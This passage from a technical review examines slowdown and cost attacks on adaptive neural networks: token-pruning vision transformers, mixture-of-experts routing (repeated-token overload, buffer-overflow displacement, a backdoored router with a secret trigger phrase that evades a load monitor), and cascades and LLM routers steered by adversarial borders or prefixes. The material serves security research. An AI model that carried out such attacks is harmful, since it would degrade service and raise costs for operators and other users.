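| AdaViT, SlowFormer | 2.25 → 3.2 | 40% | 42% | 77.3% → 0.4% |

Yehezkel and colleagues report that their attack increased the number of operations by 44 to 100%, but those figures are the share of the savings that the attack removed. The number of operations rose by 29 to 45%. Ranking the methods by this increase also reverses their order. A-ViT lost all of its savings but had the smallest increase, because it had saved the least.

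Attacks increased computation most on easy images. With ATS, images that normally needed 2.7 billion operations needed 4.2 billion under attack, while images that normally needed 3.3 billion needed only 3.9 billion.

DeSparsify barely changed the accuracy here, but that may depend on the set-up. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on ATS with half the pixel budget. The attack restored 61% of the computation that ATS had saved, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 65.1%.

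### Energy and time under token attacks

Only ATS showed a change on real hardware. The versions of A-ViT and AdaViT that Yehezkel and colleagues tested set discarded tokens to zero but still process them, so pruning and attacks make almost no difference to running time or energy. A-ViT's developers report that removing the tokens raises throughput by 38% for the small transformer and 62% for a tiny one, so an attack that undid all the pruning would make those models take about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long.

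| ATS on a graphics processor | Energy | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning, ordinary images | 3,020 mJ | 10.9 ms | 277 Mbit |
| ATS, ordinary images | 2,663 mJ | 12.8 ms | 240 Mbit |
| ATS, DeSparsify | 4,595 mJ | 13.8 ms | 329 Mbit |

The attack raised energy use by 72%, memory use by 37% and running time by 8%. The attacked network did fewer operations than the network without pruning, yet it used 52% more energy and took 27% longer. A skip-only gate can't raise the number of operations above that of the full network, but it can raise energy use and running time above the full network's, because choosing and copying tokens takes energy and time too. ATS made the network slower on this processor even with ordinary images.

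The exact energy figure may be unreliable. When Yehezkel and colleagues used the same perturbation for every image of a class, operations rose by only 10% but energy rose by 47%, and the paper gives no breakdown that would explain the difference.

### A patch in the corner

Navaneet and colleagues argue that a patch is a more realistic threat to a robot or drone than a perturbation of the whole image, because an outsider can't edit the image between the camera and the processor. Their standard patch measures 64 by 64 pixels and covers 8% of the image, or 16 of the 196 tokens, according to the supplement to *SlowFormer* (2024). The patch can affect the other tokens because attention lets every token use information from the patch.

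A patch covering only 2% of the image restored 90% of the computation A-ViT saved on a tiny transformer and 78% on a small one. A patch the size of a single token restored 27% on the tiny transformer and 16% on the small one. When the attack included a term to preserve the model's answer, a patch covering 8% of the image restored 92% of the saved computation on the tiny transformer, while accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 68.5%.

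DeSparsify's reusable perturbations, which spread small changes over the whole image, were much weaker than SlowFormer's patch. A single perturbation used on all images restored only 14 to 25% of the computation that skipping had saved. But the SlowFormer experiments pasted the patch into digital images, always in the position used in training. A printed patch in front of a camera would vary in angle, size and lighting, which could weaken it considerably.

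Ordinary adversarial patches, designed only to cause a wrong answer, often reduced computation. One cut an ATS network's computation from 0.84 to 0.61 billion operations, probably because the class token's attention was so concentrated on the patch that ATS discarded more of the other tokens.

The attack that increased computation by the largest factor restored one of the smallest shares of the skipped operations. On CIFAR-10, a tiny A-ViT network used only 0.11 billion of its 1.26 billion operations, since most tokens dropped out by the second layer. SlowFormer raised this to 0.58 billion, more than five times the usual amount, by restoring just 41% of the skipped operations. On ImageNet, the same attack restored 100% of them, but computation rose by a factor of only about 1.4.

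### Dropping words

Some language models also discard tokens between layers. Transkimmer, for example, uses a small network at each layer to predict which tokens to keep. *No-Skim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Transkimmer, tested on BERT and RoBERTa. The attack finds the word that most affects the number of surviving tokens, tries replacements or inserted characters, keeps the best change, then repeats.

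Changing five words raised the average share of tokens still active in a layer from 0.458 to 0.674 for BERT on film reviews and from 0.514 to 0.754 for RoBERTa on a paraphrase task, an increase of 47% in each case. Zhang and colleagues report that computation rose by over 145%, which their token counts don't support. They may have meant that it rose to 145% of the original amount. Across both models and both tasks, the strongest attacks restored 22 to 49% of the discarded tokens.

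An attacker without access to the model can divide the response time by the number of tokens, estimated with a public tokenizer. This attack raised BERT's share on film reviews to 0.617, not far below the white-box result. However, the reviews average 25 words, so five changes alter a fifth of the text. Accuracy on them fell from 90% to about 74%, and each altered text took 42 seconds to find.

### Attacks on energy readings and on step sizes

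EREBA, a 2022 attack by Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues, targets adaptive image networks without access to their internals. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say it tries to maximise an estimate of the network's energy use. The reported increase of 2,000%, to 21 times the ordinary energy, is hard to reconcile with a gate that only skips computation, because ordinary inputs would have to use less than 5% of the full network's energy. SkipNet's headroom was only 1.6 and 2 on two sets of small images, and even the tiny A-ViT's was only about 11 on CIFAR-10.

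The figure might come from single images that normally skip almost everything, or it might include only the energy above the device's idle level, which makes the baseline small. It is unclear whether either explanation is right, so the figure is weak evidence of the average slowdown. The evidence that black-box attacks can work at all is stronger for early exits and for No-Skim.

AntiNODE (2023) targets neural ODEs, which replace the stack of layers with an equation for how the activations change over time. A program called a solver follows the equation in steps. If it estimates that a step has introduced too much error, it tries a smaller one, which leads to more evaluations of the network. The solver therefore controls how much computation runs, with no preset limit, and the attack looks for inputs that force it to take small steps.

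*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) proposes a solver that chooses its step sizes from a grid, with little loss of efficiency. The solver can therefore take only a finite number of paths from start to finish. This is meant to help prove that predictions are stable, but it might also help prove a limit on how much computation the solver uses.

### Is every smooth gate steerable?

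The attacks on layers, channels and tokens partly support the argument about smooth gates in Goyal and colleagues' survey, since an attacker can usually make the network do some extra computation. But a smooth score only guarantees the attacker a direction in which to change the image. The threshold may still be out of reach, and a score very close to 0 barely changes when the image changes slightly. Even with full access to the weights, GradMDM restored just 30% of the computation that the reinforcement-learning SkipNet had saved on CIFAR-10.

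Smoothness isn't strictly necessary either. No-Skim's black-box version uses no gradients and keeps the inputs that take longest to process. But an attacker does need information about the particular gate. Perturbations made for one token-pruning method mostly had little effect on the others, although Yehezkel and colleagues could attack all three by training against them together. GradMDM's transfer results are more mixed. Perturbations made for SkipNet restored 93.7% of the computation that ManiDP saved, but only 42.5% of the computation saved by the reinforcement-learning SkipNet, which has the same kind of gates as the SkipNet they were made for.

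It is also unclear which designs resist these attacks best. Yehezkel and colleagues suggest that gates with more parameters are more robust, since AdaViT, which uses decision networks, lost a smaller share of its savings than A-ViT, which uses a single neuron. Coalson and colleagues concluded the opposite about early exits.

The attack couldn't restore all of AdaViT's computation because AdaViT's decision networks discarded every token in blocks 4, 10 and 12, on ordinary and attacked images alike. In the other blocks, the attack kept as many tokens as it could. Navaneet and colleagues also tried a patch as large as the whole image, but it reached only 4.18 of the 4.6 billion operations. By that measure, about 18% of AdaViT's savings don't depend on the input, and its owner could get them by deleting the parts of the network that are always skipped.

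## Does fixing the amount of work in advance remove the problem?

Gates on layers, channels and tokens make the total computation depend on the input. An engineer can instead fix the total in advance and use the input only to determine where the computation goes. The headroom in operations is then 1, so a slowdown attack can't add operations.

### Two ways to fix the total

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the $k$ highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, has 8 experts in each layer and runs exactly 2 of them per token regardless of the prompt, so each token uses 12.9 billion of the model's 46.7 billion weights.

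*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the number of tokens that a block of the network processes. A router scores every token in a sequence, and the block processes only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. The rest skip it. In the best version, every second block processed 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%, whatever the text.

This limit disappears when the model writes text. Whether a token ranks among the top 256 depends partly on the tokens after it, which don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues therefore train the model to predict whether each token would have made the cut, and the block runs whenever the prediction is yes. On held-out text, these predictions were at least 97% accurate, but nothing limits how many of them can be yes. The result is an ordinary skip-only gate. If an input opened it for every token, the work that grows in proportion to the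 number of tokens would rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.125} \approx 1.8$$

Raposo and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs, so it is unclear how close an attacker could get to this figure.

### The same total, unevenly spread

Mixture-of-experts models keep to a fixed number of experts per token while generating text, but the load on each expert can still vary. Suppose a layer has 4 experts, each on its own device, and processes 8 tokens with 2 experts per token, which always makes 16 assignments. If each assignment takes one unit of time, the layer takes as many units as its busiest expert has assignments.

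| Routing | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Total work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Uneven | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| All tokens to the same two experts | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The worst case takes twice as long as the best, with the same number of operations. For $D$ devices that each hold $E_d$ experts, the busiest device can receive at most

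$$D \cdot \frac{\min(k, E_d)}{k}$$

times its fair share. This gives 2 in the example. With only two devices, the maximum is also 2, but the attacker needs luck. If experts 1 and 2 are on the same device, it does all the work. If they are on different devices, the load is even and nothing slows down.

### One token, repeated thousands of times

Large models often run this way, with their experts spread over several GPUs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, found that an attacker can overload one GPU with a prompt that repeats a single token. Repetition dominates the model's internal representation of the text, so the router sends nearly all the tokens to the same experts. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or to search for an effective prompt. On the two models tested for the effect of prompt length, prompts of 100 and 16,000 tokens concentrated the load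 about equally.

Huang and colleagues ran the models on their own GPUs and compared 200 repetitive prompts with 200 ordinary ones, each 20,000 tokens long. The table shows how much longer the expert layers took on the busiest GPU. The last column gives the highest possible load on one GPU, calculated from the formula above.

| Model | Experts per token | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs | Ceiling, 8 GPUs |
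|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 1.49× | 1.82× | 2.65× | 4× |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 of 16 | 1.59× | 1.92× | 1.97× | 8× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.20× | 1.28× | 1.49× | 8× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 1.01× | 1.13× | 1.35× | 8× |
| Kimi-Linear | 8 of 256 | 1.03× | 1.05× | 1.07× | 8× |

The attack slows Mixtral most. In models that send each token to several of many small experts, the overloaded experts are usually on different GPUs, and the attacker can't control which GPUs.

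For the whole Mixtral model on eight GPUs, the time to the first token of the answer rose by a factor of 2.48 when every request in the batch was hostile, and by a factor of 1.61 when half were. We would expect a smaller slowdown in a mixed batch. If hostile tokens make up a share $q$ of the batch and the others spread evenly across the GPUs, the busiest GPU gets at most $1 + 3q$ times its fair share. This limit is 4 for a fully hostile batch, 2.5 when half the tokens are hostile and 1.3 when a tenth are.

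The paper's best-known figure, a slowdown of 3.06 times on Mixtral, comes from a commercial service whose hardware is unknown. Repetitive prompts took 25.8 seconds on average and ordinary ones 5.3 seconds, and 3.06 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio. The service tests are harder to interpret than the local ones. Llama-3-8B, which has no experts to overload, also slowed by a factor of at least 1.16. Kimi-Linear slowed by a factor of at least 4.7 in the service test but by only 7% in the local test on eight GPUs. Huang and colleagues infer that some services use more GPUs. This is possible, but the Llama result suggests that other causes contribute too.

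The attack also affects only the reading of the prompt. When a model writes, each request adds one token at a time, and loading the experts' weights from memory takes most of the time. An attacker would therefore want varied tokens at this stage, to activate more experts. But the attacker could add little to a large batch, since according to *XShare* (2026), a batch of 32 tokens already activates 62% of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 64 activates 95%.

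Even an extreme imbalance between GPUs may cause only a moderate delay. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a malicious supplier who alters Mixtral's router so that a secret phrase sends 94.5% of the assignments to one of four GPUs. That GPU received an estimated 49 times as many tokens as each of the others, but the 99th-percentile wait for the first token rose by only 43%, and throughput fell by 14%. A monitor that raised an alarm at 1.3 times the fair share missed the attack when a tenth of the prompts contained the phrase, but at that level the busiest GPU had only 1.21 times its fair share.

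*Misrouter* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also steer routing with more carefully crafted prompts, but it measures how often models gave harmful answers, not how much time or energy they used.

### Competition for places

An operator can cap the number of tokens each expert processes per batch. Once an expert reaches its cap, further tokens skip it and pass unchanged to the next layer. This limits the delay caused by the busiest expert, but one request's tokens can now use up capacity that other requests in the same batch need.

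Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. For a batch of $B$ requests with $T$ tokens each, and $n$ experts, the usual capacity of one expert is

$$\text{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right)$$

where $C$ sets how much slack there is. In the 8-token example with $C = 1$, each expert has 4 places. Suppose the first four tokens belong to an attacker and the last four to another user, and the router ranks expert 1 first and expert 2 second for all of them. The attacker's tokens fill both experts, and the user's tokens get neither. The layer finishes in 4 units of time instead of 8, but the user's answer may now be wrong. An attack on resources has become an attack on integrity.

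In the experiment, the user's prompt asked Mixtral for 1+1. Hayes and colleagues filled the other seven places in the batch with random tokens and repeatedly changed some of them, keeping any change that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and displaced one token of the user's prompt. The model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1". In a second test, the attack displaced all six of the user's tokens that would have gone to a chosen expert, but this required access to the model's internals.

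The demonstration depended on favourable conditions. The attacker controlled the rest of the batch, put the user's prompt last and could see the model's output probabilities. The correct answer also had only a narrow lead, with a probability of 25.9% against about 20% for "1". Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add a limit of 38 places for 96 tokens. The attack failed with 48 places or more. When they put the same hostile requests in a batch with two other sums, one answer changed.

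Most current systems for language models don't meet the first condition, a capacity limit. Huang and colleagues explain that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, process surplus tokens one after another instead of dropping them. That prevents this kind of displacement, but it is also why RepetitionCurse works. Image models are more exposed because, according to *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), mixture-of-experts vision models typically still drop surplus tokens, so the result for an image can depend on batch size. Capacity limits can also compromise privacy. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how an attacker can confirm a guess about another user's prompt by observing whether an expert drops the attacker's own token.

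Requests may affect each other slightly even without capacity limits. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which two mixture-of-experts models gave different completions depending on what else was in the batch. However, one of two models without experts did the same, and the tests didn't record the router's choices, so the cause may be rounding in the arithmetic. The tests also don't show that an attacker could choose how a completion changes.

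### What it costs to balance the load

Developers usually train the router with a penalty of the form

$$n \sum_{e=1}^{n} f_e P_e$$

where $f_e$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $e$ and $P_e$ is the average probability the router gives it. The penalty encourages an even load across the training data and costs nothing afterwards, but it doesn't constrain any particular prompt. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, found that ordinary test questions could send more than seven times the average load to one expert in OLMoE, a model that uses 8 of 64 experts per token. The maximum possible is eight times.

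An operator can also move experts between GPUs. DeepSeek's load balancer does this periodically, based on recent traffic. Huang and colleagues tested it after ordinary traffic and again after attack prompts, and compared it with their own placement, which separates the experts that receive the most repeated tokens. The table shows their scores converted into the busiest GPU's load under attack, as a multiple of its fair share.

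| Model and GPUs | Balancer, ordinary traffic | Balancer, after seeing the attack | Attack-aware placement | Best possible if all tokens use the same experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 | 2.2× | 2.2× | 2.1× | 2× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 | 4.0× | 3.5× | 2.1× | 2× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 64 | 9.4× | 8.3× | 8.0× | 8× |
| Llama-4-Scout, 4 | 4.0× | 4.0× | 4.0× | 4× |

The last column follows from arithmetic. If every token uses the same $k$ experts, at most $k$ GPUs have any work, so the busiest has at least $D/k$ times its fair share. The attack-aware placement nearly reaches this limit, so moving experts around can't help much more.

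Spare copies of an expert can lower the limit, because they can share its tokens. DeepSeek-V3 duplicates its busiest experts, according to He and colleagues. But each copy takes up GPU memory, and the operator has to know which experts to copy. In most of Qwen3's middle layers, repeated tokens go overwhelmingly to a few experts, so copying those might be enough. In its first three layers and its last, different tokens overload different experts, so an attacker could respond to new copies by repeating another token.

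A filter for repetitive prompts would stop the simplest version of the attack. Such prompts are extremely predictable, so a second language model could be used to detect them. But Huang and colleagues warn that a strict threshold might also reject legitimate code, and that running a second model on every request adds delay. None of the commercial services they tested rejected their prompts.

He and colleagues propose bringing capacity limits back to language models. On OLMoE, dropping surplus tokens made the expert layers 30% faster and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. When experts had room for 1.5 times the average load, dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores reduced average accuracy from 64.0% to 63.1%, while dropping whichever came last reduced it to 55.1%. Ranking by score also removes any advantage an attacker would get from coming first in the batch, though hostile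 tokens with high scores could still displace other users' tokens.

Hayes and colleagues found that shuffling the batch, giving experts more places, or choosing experts partly at random each stopped their attack. They don't consider any of these a guarantee, and their search for hostile inputs was weak. Each expert would need enough places for every token in the batch to rule out displacement completely, but reserving that much space wastes memory and computation.

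Using a fixed number of experts per token limits the number of operations for any input, but it doesn't limit how long those operations take or ensure that users in the same batch get equal service. When the router sends an expert more tokens than it can process in time, the system has to make the whole batch wait, drop some tokens, or send some to an expert the router ranked lower. In all three cases, an attacker who causes the overload can worsen service for other users.

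## What happens when the gate hands hard inputs to a larger model?

The gates described so far control how much of one network runs, but a gate can also select which of several models handles an input. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and a larger one takes over if the small model's confidence is too low. Device-to-cloud offloading is a cascade split between two machines, with the small model on a phone or camera and the large one in a data centre. A router selects a model before any has answered, by estimating from the query which one will be good enough.

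Companies already use such systems to cut costs. According to *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026), Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry uses a language model to choose between small, fast models and GPT-5, with reported savings of up to 60%.

### How much more the larger model costs

In a cascade, every input uses the small model, and a share $q$ of ordinary inputs also uses the large one. If the large model costs $r$ times as much as the small one and the gate costs almost nothing, then

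$$\text{headroom} = \frac{1 + r}{1 + q\,r}$$

A router runs only one model per query, so its headroom is $r/(1 - q + q\,r)$, which is nearly the same when $r$ is large.

The open models Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B answer questions about images and have about 2 and 32 billion weights. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the larger model does about 16 times as much computation as the smaller one ($r \approx 16$) if their answers are the same length. If an attacker gets the gate to pass on an input that the small model would have answered alone, both models run, and the input takes about 17 times as much computation. In a 12-layer network with an exit after each layer, an attacker can increase computation by a factor of at most 12. An engineer can raise $r$ much further by choosing a larger second model.

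Averaged over all traffic, the cascade's headroom depends on how often ordinary inputs already reach the large model. With $r = 16$, the headroom is about 15 if 1% of them do, 6.5 if 10% do, and 1.9 if half do. A fully attacked cascade also uses about 6% more computation than sending every input straight to the large model, because the small model's work is wasted.

### Users who want the better model

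In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked cascades built from these two Qwen models and from two of Google's Gemma 4 models. Their attacker is a user who wants the large model's answers at the small model's price. The user adds a patterned border, 16 pixels wide, that covers about 14% of each image. The same border works with any image and question.

To make the border, the attacker needs the small model's output probabilities, which anyone can get if the model is public. They don't need to know how the operator measures confidence or where the threshold is. The method first flattens the small model's probabilities on the clean image, making them more even but keeping the most likely words in the same order. It then adjusts the border until the model produces the flattened probabilities on the bordered image. A uniform target, like the one DeepSloth used against early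 exits, worked less well. In a test with the Gemma models, the cascade's accuracy was 73% with the uniform target and 90% with the flattened one.

With the flattened target, nearly every query reached the large model, even when the operator had set the threshold to pass on only 10% of them. At that setting, the Gemma cascade's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 74% to 90%. So the attacker gets better answers, and an operator who charges a flat price pays for them. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the extra computation, but for the Qwen pair, the formula gives a total of about 6.5 times the usual amount.

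The evidence for text cascades is weaker. Sun and colleagues add a suffix to each query. One part of the suffix makes the small model answer wrongly, and another makes the gate pass the query to the larger model. The attack raised token use by at most 149% and running time by at most 109%. On three text-classification tasks for which they give full figures, token use rose by 38 to 67%. They also report that their suffixes transfer to cascades built from other models, but the main transfer tests used a version designed to cause wrong answers. That version lowered token use in every test, by 14 to 57%, because more queries stopped at the small model.

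### From the device to the cloud

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, attacked EdgeBoost, a published offloading system that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. Its gate uses the margin between the two most likely classes,

$$m(x) = p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)$$

and sends the image to the cloud if the margin is below 0.72. If the small model gives "fox" a probability of 0.85 and "wolf" 0.05, the image stays on the device. At 0.80 and 0.12, it goes to the cloud. The attacker therefore doesn't need to confuse the small model, only to make it slightly less than very sure.

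The attack follows the gradient of $\max(m(x+\delta) - 0.72 + 0.02,\; 0)$, which reaches zero once the margin $m$ falls to 0.70. It could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, multiplying cloud demand by 2.16. A limit of 0.5/255 was enough, while random changes of that size had almost no effect. Gates based on the highest probability or on entropy failed in the same way.

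The factor is small because almost half of the images went to the cloud even without an attack. The large model takes 27.4 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, and the small one takes 1.3 milliseconds on the device, so $r$ in running time is about 21. But because $q = 0.46$, sending every image to the cloud only raises the average computing time per image from 13.9 to 28.7 milliseconds. By contrast, DeepSloth raised cloud demand about 19-fold on the split MSDNet, which ordinarily sent only 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the cloud.

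Weaker attackers also had considerable success.

| What the attacker uses | Sent to cloud, ordinary | Sent to cloud, attacked | Cloud demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's weights, separate perturbation per image | 46.3% | 99.9% | 2.16× |
| Routing decisions only | 46.3% | 88.5% | 1.91× |
| One perturbation for all images | 45.9% | 78.8% | 1.72× |
| Weights of a similar model | 46.3% | 69.4% | 1.50× |

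The attacker who sees only routing decisions first submits the unchanged image. If it stays on the device, the attacker tries up to 30 random patterns, each moving every pixel value up or down by 8 steps, and stops when one sends the image to the cloud. This takes at most 31 queries and requires no knowledge of the model. The attacker could probably infer each decision from the response time, since the large model takes 21 times as long, but nobody has tested this over a real network with variable delays.

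An attacker who can choose the images doesn't need to alter them. Since 46% of ordinary photographs go to the cloud, an attacker who tries eight has a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. The perturbation matters when the attacker has to use a particular image, such as one from someone else's camera.

Most users would still get the right answer. On the 999 images that the attack sent to the cloud, a large model was right for 90.6% of the clean versions and 82.4% of the altered ones. The operator pays for the extra cloud computation, and the device's owner has to send more images over the network.

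### How twice the demand becomes a tenfold wait

Other users can lose more than either of them, because their images wait in the same queue. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes the same problem for shared serving resources in general, where the harm falls on other customers as well as the person who sends the request.

Suppose that 50 images arrive per second across all devices. At ordinary rates, 23 of them go to the cloud, which can process 36.5 per second and is therefore busy 63% of the time. If attackers submit a share $\varphi$ of the images and all of theirs go to the cloud, the load is

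$$50\,\bigl[(1-\varphi)\times 0.46 + \varphi\bigr]$$

images per second. With $\varphi = 0.4$ the cloud is busy 93% of the time, and with $\varphi = 0.5$ it has no spare capacity. The total number of images hasn't changed.

Waiting time grows much faster than load. In the simplest model of a queue, with capacity $\mu$ and a busy share $\rho$, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{\mu\,(1-\rho)}$$

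This gives a wait of 47 milliseconds at $\rho = 0.63$ and 364 milliseconds at $\rho = 0.93$, an almost eightfold increase for a rise in load of less than half. A server that is nearly always busy has little spare capacity to clear the backlog after a burst of arrivals.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues simulated a more realistic queue, with measured processing times and room for 64 images. They report the 99th-percentile latency of ordinary users' cloud requests, which is the time that only 1% of those requests exceed. The table compares four arrival patterns, with half of the images from attackers.

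| How images arrive | No attack | Attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each device at a steady rhythm, starting at a random moment | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8× |
| Independently at random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.5× |
| In groups of four per device | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.4× |
| All devices at the same moment | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.3× |

The latency under attack is about the same in every row, and the factor varies because the ordinary latency varies. If all devices send their images at once, a queue forms every second even without an attacker.

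The size of the queue largely determines the latency under attack. A full queue of 64 images at 27.4 milliseconds each takes 1.75 seconds to clear, and the simulated latency levels off at almost exactly this value as attackers send more images. Once the queue is full, the cloud rejects new requests. A shorter queue would reduce the longest wait but reject more images.

The simulation also assumes that half of all traffic is hostile. With 40%, the factor for devices at a steady rhythm is only 2.0. The simulated cloud processes one image at a time, whereas a real one would probably process several together and have more spare capacity. The same paper proposes a defence called Bounded Escalation, which limits how many images the cloud accepts but does not try to detect altered ones.

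### A prefix that makes any question look hard

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked systems that choose which language model answers a query. Each router they attacked scores how much a query needs the stronger model and sends it there if the score reaches a threshold. They found short strings of tokens that raise this score when placed before any query.

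The search starts with a string of identical tokens, such as exclamation marks. In each round it picks one position at random, tries 32 random replacements there, and keeps whichever gives the highest score. It runs for at most 100 rounds and needs no gradients. To find a prefix that works on every query, the attacker scores the string with no query attached. This took about half an hour for the slowest router.

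The researchers attacked four open routers, each with its threshold set to send about half of the queries to the strong model. When they had access to the router, their prefixes redirected 73 to 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model, and never moved a query the other way. Prefixes made for one router were less reliable on another. When the researchers made a separate prefix for each query, the transferred prefixes redirected between 11% and 100% of these queries, and at least half in 31 of 36 combinations of routers and question sets.

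The strange prefix usually did not affect how the strong model answered. On school maths problems, where the strong model was much better than the weak one, the prefixes raised the share of correct answers from 44–50% to 63–67%. Shafran and colleagues therefore describe two motives for the attack, which the application's developer pays for in either case. One attacker wants to run up the application's bill. Another wants cheap access to the strong model, and can get it by redirecting every query if the application charges less per query than the strong model's provider does.

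The same prefixes also had some effect on commercial routers, which the researchers tested in late 2024 with 72 open-ended questions.

| Service | Ordinary share sent to strong model | Effect of the prefixes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Redirected 79–91% of the other queries | 1.7× |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of 40 prefixes redirected every query, the rest none | Over 8× with an effective prefix |
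| NotDiamond | 82% | Redirected 15–21% of the other queries | Not reported |

These differences reflect how many queries each router already sent to the strong model. Unify sent half of them there, so an attack could hardly more than double the cost. OpenRouter almost always chose a cheap model, so a successful attack raised the cost far more. NotDiamond already sent 82% of queries to the strong model. The prefixes redirected a fifth of the remaining 18%, which is less than 4% of all queries, and also sent 1 to 3% of the other queries down to the weak model. But NotDiamond also seems harder to fool. With a different strong model, which ordinarily received only 54% of the queries, the prefixes still redirected just 13 to 16% of the rest.

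*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later tested attackers with even less information, including one who never sees a router. This attacker collects difficult questions, asks a language model to summarise what they have in common, and uses the summary as a prefix. The researchers also found that successful prefixes often resemble complex queries in the router's internal representation, which would explain why a prefix can transfer between routers trained on similar data. Shafran and colleagues had found the router built on a language model the hardest to fool on open-ended questions, but in the newer tests, attacks meant to raise costs succeeded against it every time on nearly all the question sets.

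Directly asking for the strong model, with an instruction such as "treat the following query as complex", didn't work on the original four routers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) still counts direct instructions to the router as a real risk. They may work better when the router is a general language model that follows instructions. The review also warns that if a router learns from its own traffic, an attacker could send queries that bias its later decisions. It reports that none of the systems it covers addresses this.

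Some routers waste money even when nobody is attacking them. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), one router sent every question in a set of simple maths problems to the strong model, along with 92% of simple programming tasks. Anyone could raise the bill of an application that uses this router by sending the application simple maths problems.

### When one model's output decides which others run

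Many video-analysis systems chain specialised models. In a traffic-monitoring pipeline, a detector draws boxes around people and cars, and the label on each box acts as the gate, sending people to a face recogniser and cars to a number-plate reader. Unlike a cascade, which calls the large model at most once per input, this pipeline calls the next model once per box, so an attacker can multiply the number of calls as well as choose which model receives them.

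Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *AESOP* that the choice of path matters more than the strength of the perturbation. In one version of the traffic pipeline, reading a plate takes about 332 billion operations and recognising a face about 10 billion, so a falsely detected car adds roughly 32 times as much computation as a falsely detected person. Their attack first estimates how much it could increase each model's computation, then picks the path with the highest total. It then alters the image, by at most 4% of the pixel range, to fill it with false objects of the class that triggers that path.

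On a pipeline for watching expressways, the path-based attack multiplied the number of operations by 2,407. With the same budget, the strongest of three earlier attacks, which target only the detector at the front, multiplied them by 117. On a wildlife pipeline, which sends only elephants to a second classifier, one of the earlier attacks even reduced the operations by 4%, because its false objects weren't elephants. The path-based attack raised the number of elephants detected per image from 0.06 to 1,277.

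The largest factors need some caution because the five pipelines behind them use models with untrained weights, whose detectors may be easier to flood than trained ones. In a smart-home pipeline, the operation count rose 870-fold, but total running time only doubled. That count starts from 3.25 billion operations per image, which is too few to include the large language model at the end of the pipeline. The worst path also depends on whether operations or time is measured. In the traffic pipeline, false cars raised operations 983-fold and time 87-fold, while false people raised operations 336-fold and time 305-fold. False people raised time more because the many small face-recognition calls ran mostly one after another.

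When the attacker had access only to a similar detector, operations rose by a factor of 3.6 to 58. This is still a larger increase than most attacks within a single network achieve with full access.

The researchers also built a traffic pipeline from trained models and ran ten images through it. The attack multiplied the pipeline's operations by 66. That figure is probably a better guide to real systems than 2,407. The table shows what happened as they added common ways of managing load.

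| Set-up | Images per second | Plate-reader calls run | Calls dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, detector must be more confident | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| As above, in batches of 16 | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| As above, with limited buffers between models | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

Batching doubled the speed by spreading out the fixed overhead of each call, but the plate reader still had to process all the false cars. Buffers of limited size restored about two thirds of the ordinary speed by discarding 96% of the calls. Li and colleagues conclude that a city using such a system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. They didn't measure this, and most of the discarded calls were for cars that didn't exist. But a full buffer discards calls for real and false cars alike, so the records would miss an unknown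 number of real vehicles while the system appeared to run at a reasonable speed.

If buffers aren't limited, everyone whose images come later has to wait longer. In a separate run of 100 images, attacking just one raised the total time from 151 to 314 seconds.

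## Can a reasoning model be made to think longer than it needs to?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its thinking, before it answers. It usually writes more thinking for hard problems than for easy ones, so reasoning is also a form of adaptive inference.

### The decision to stop

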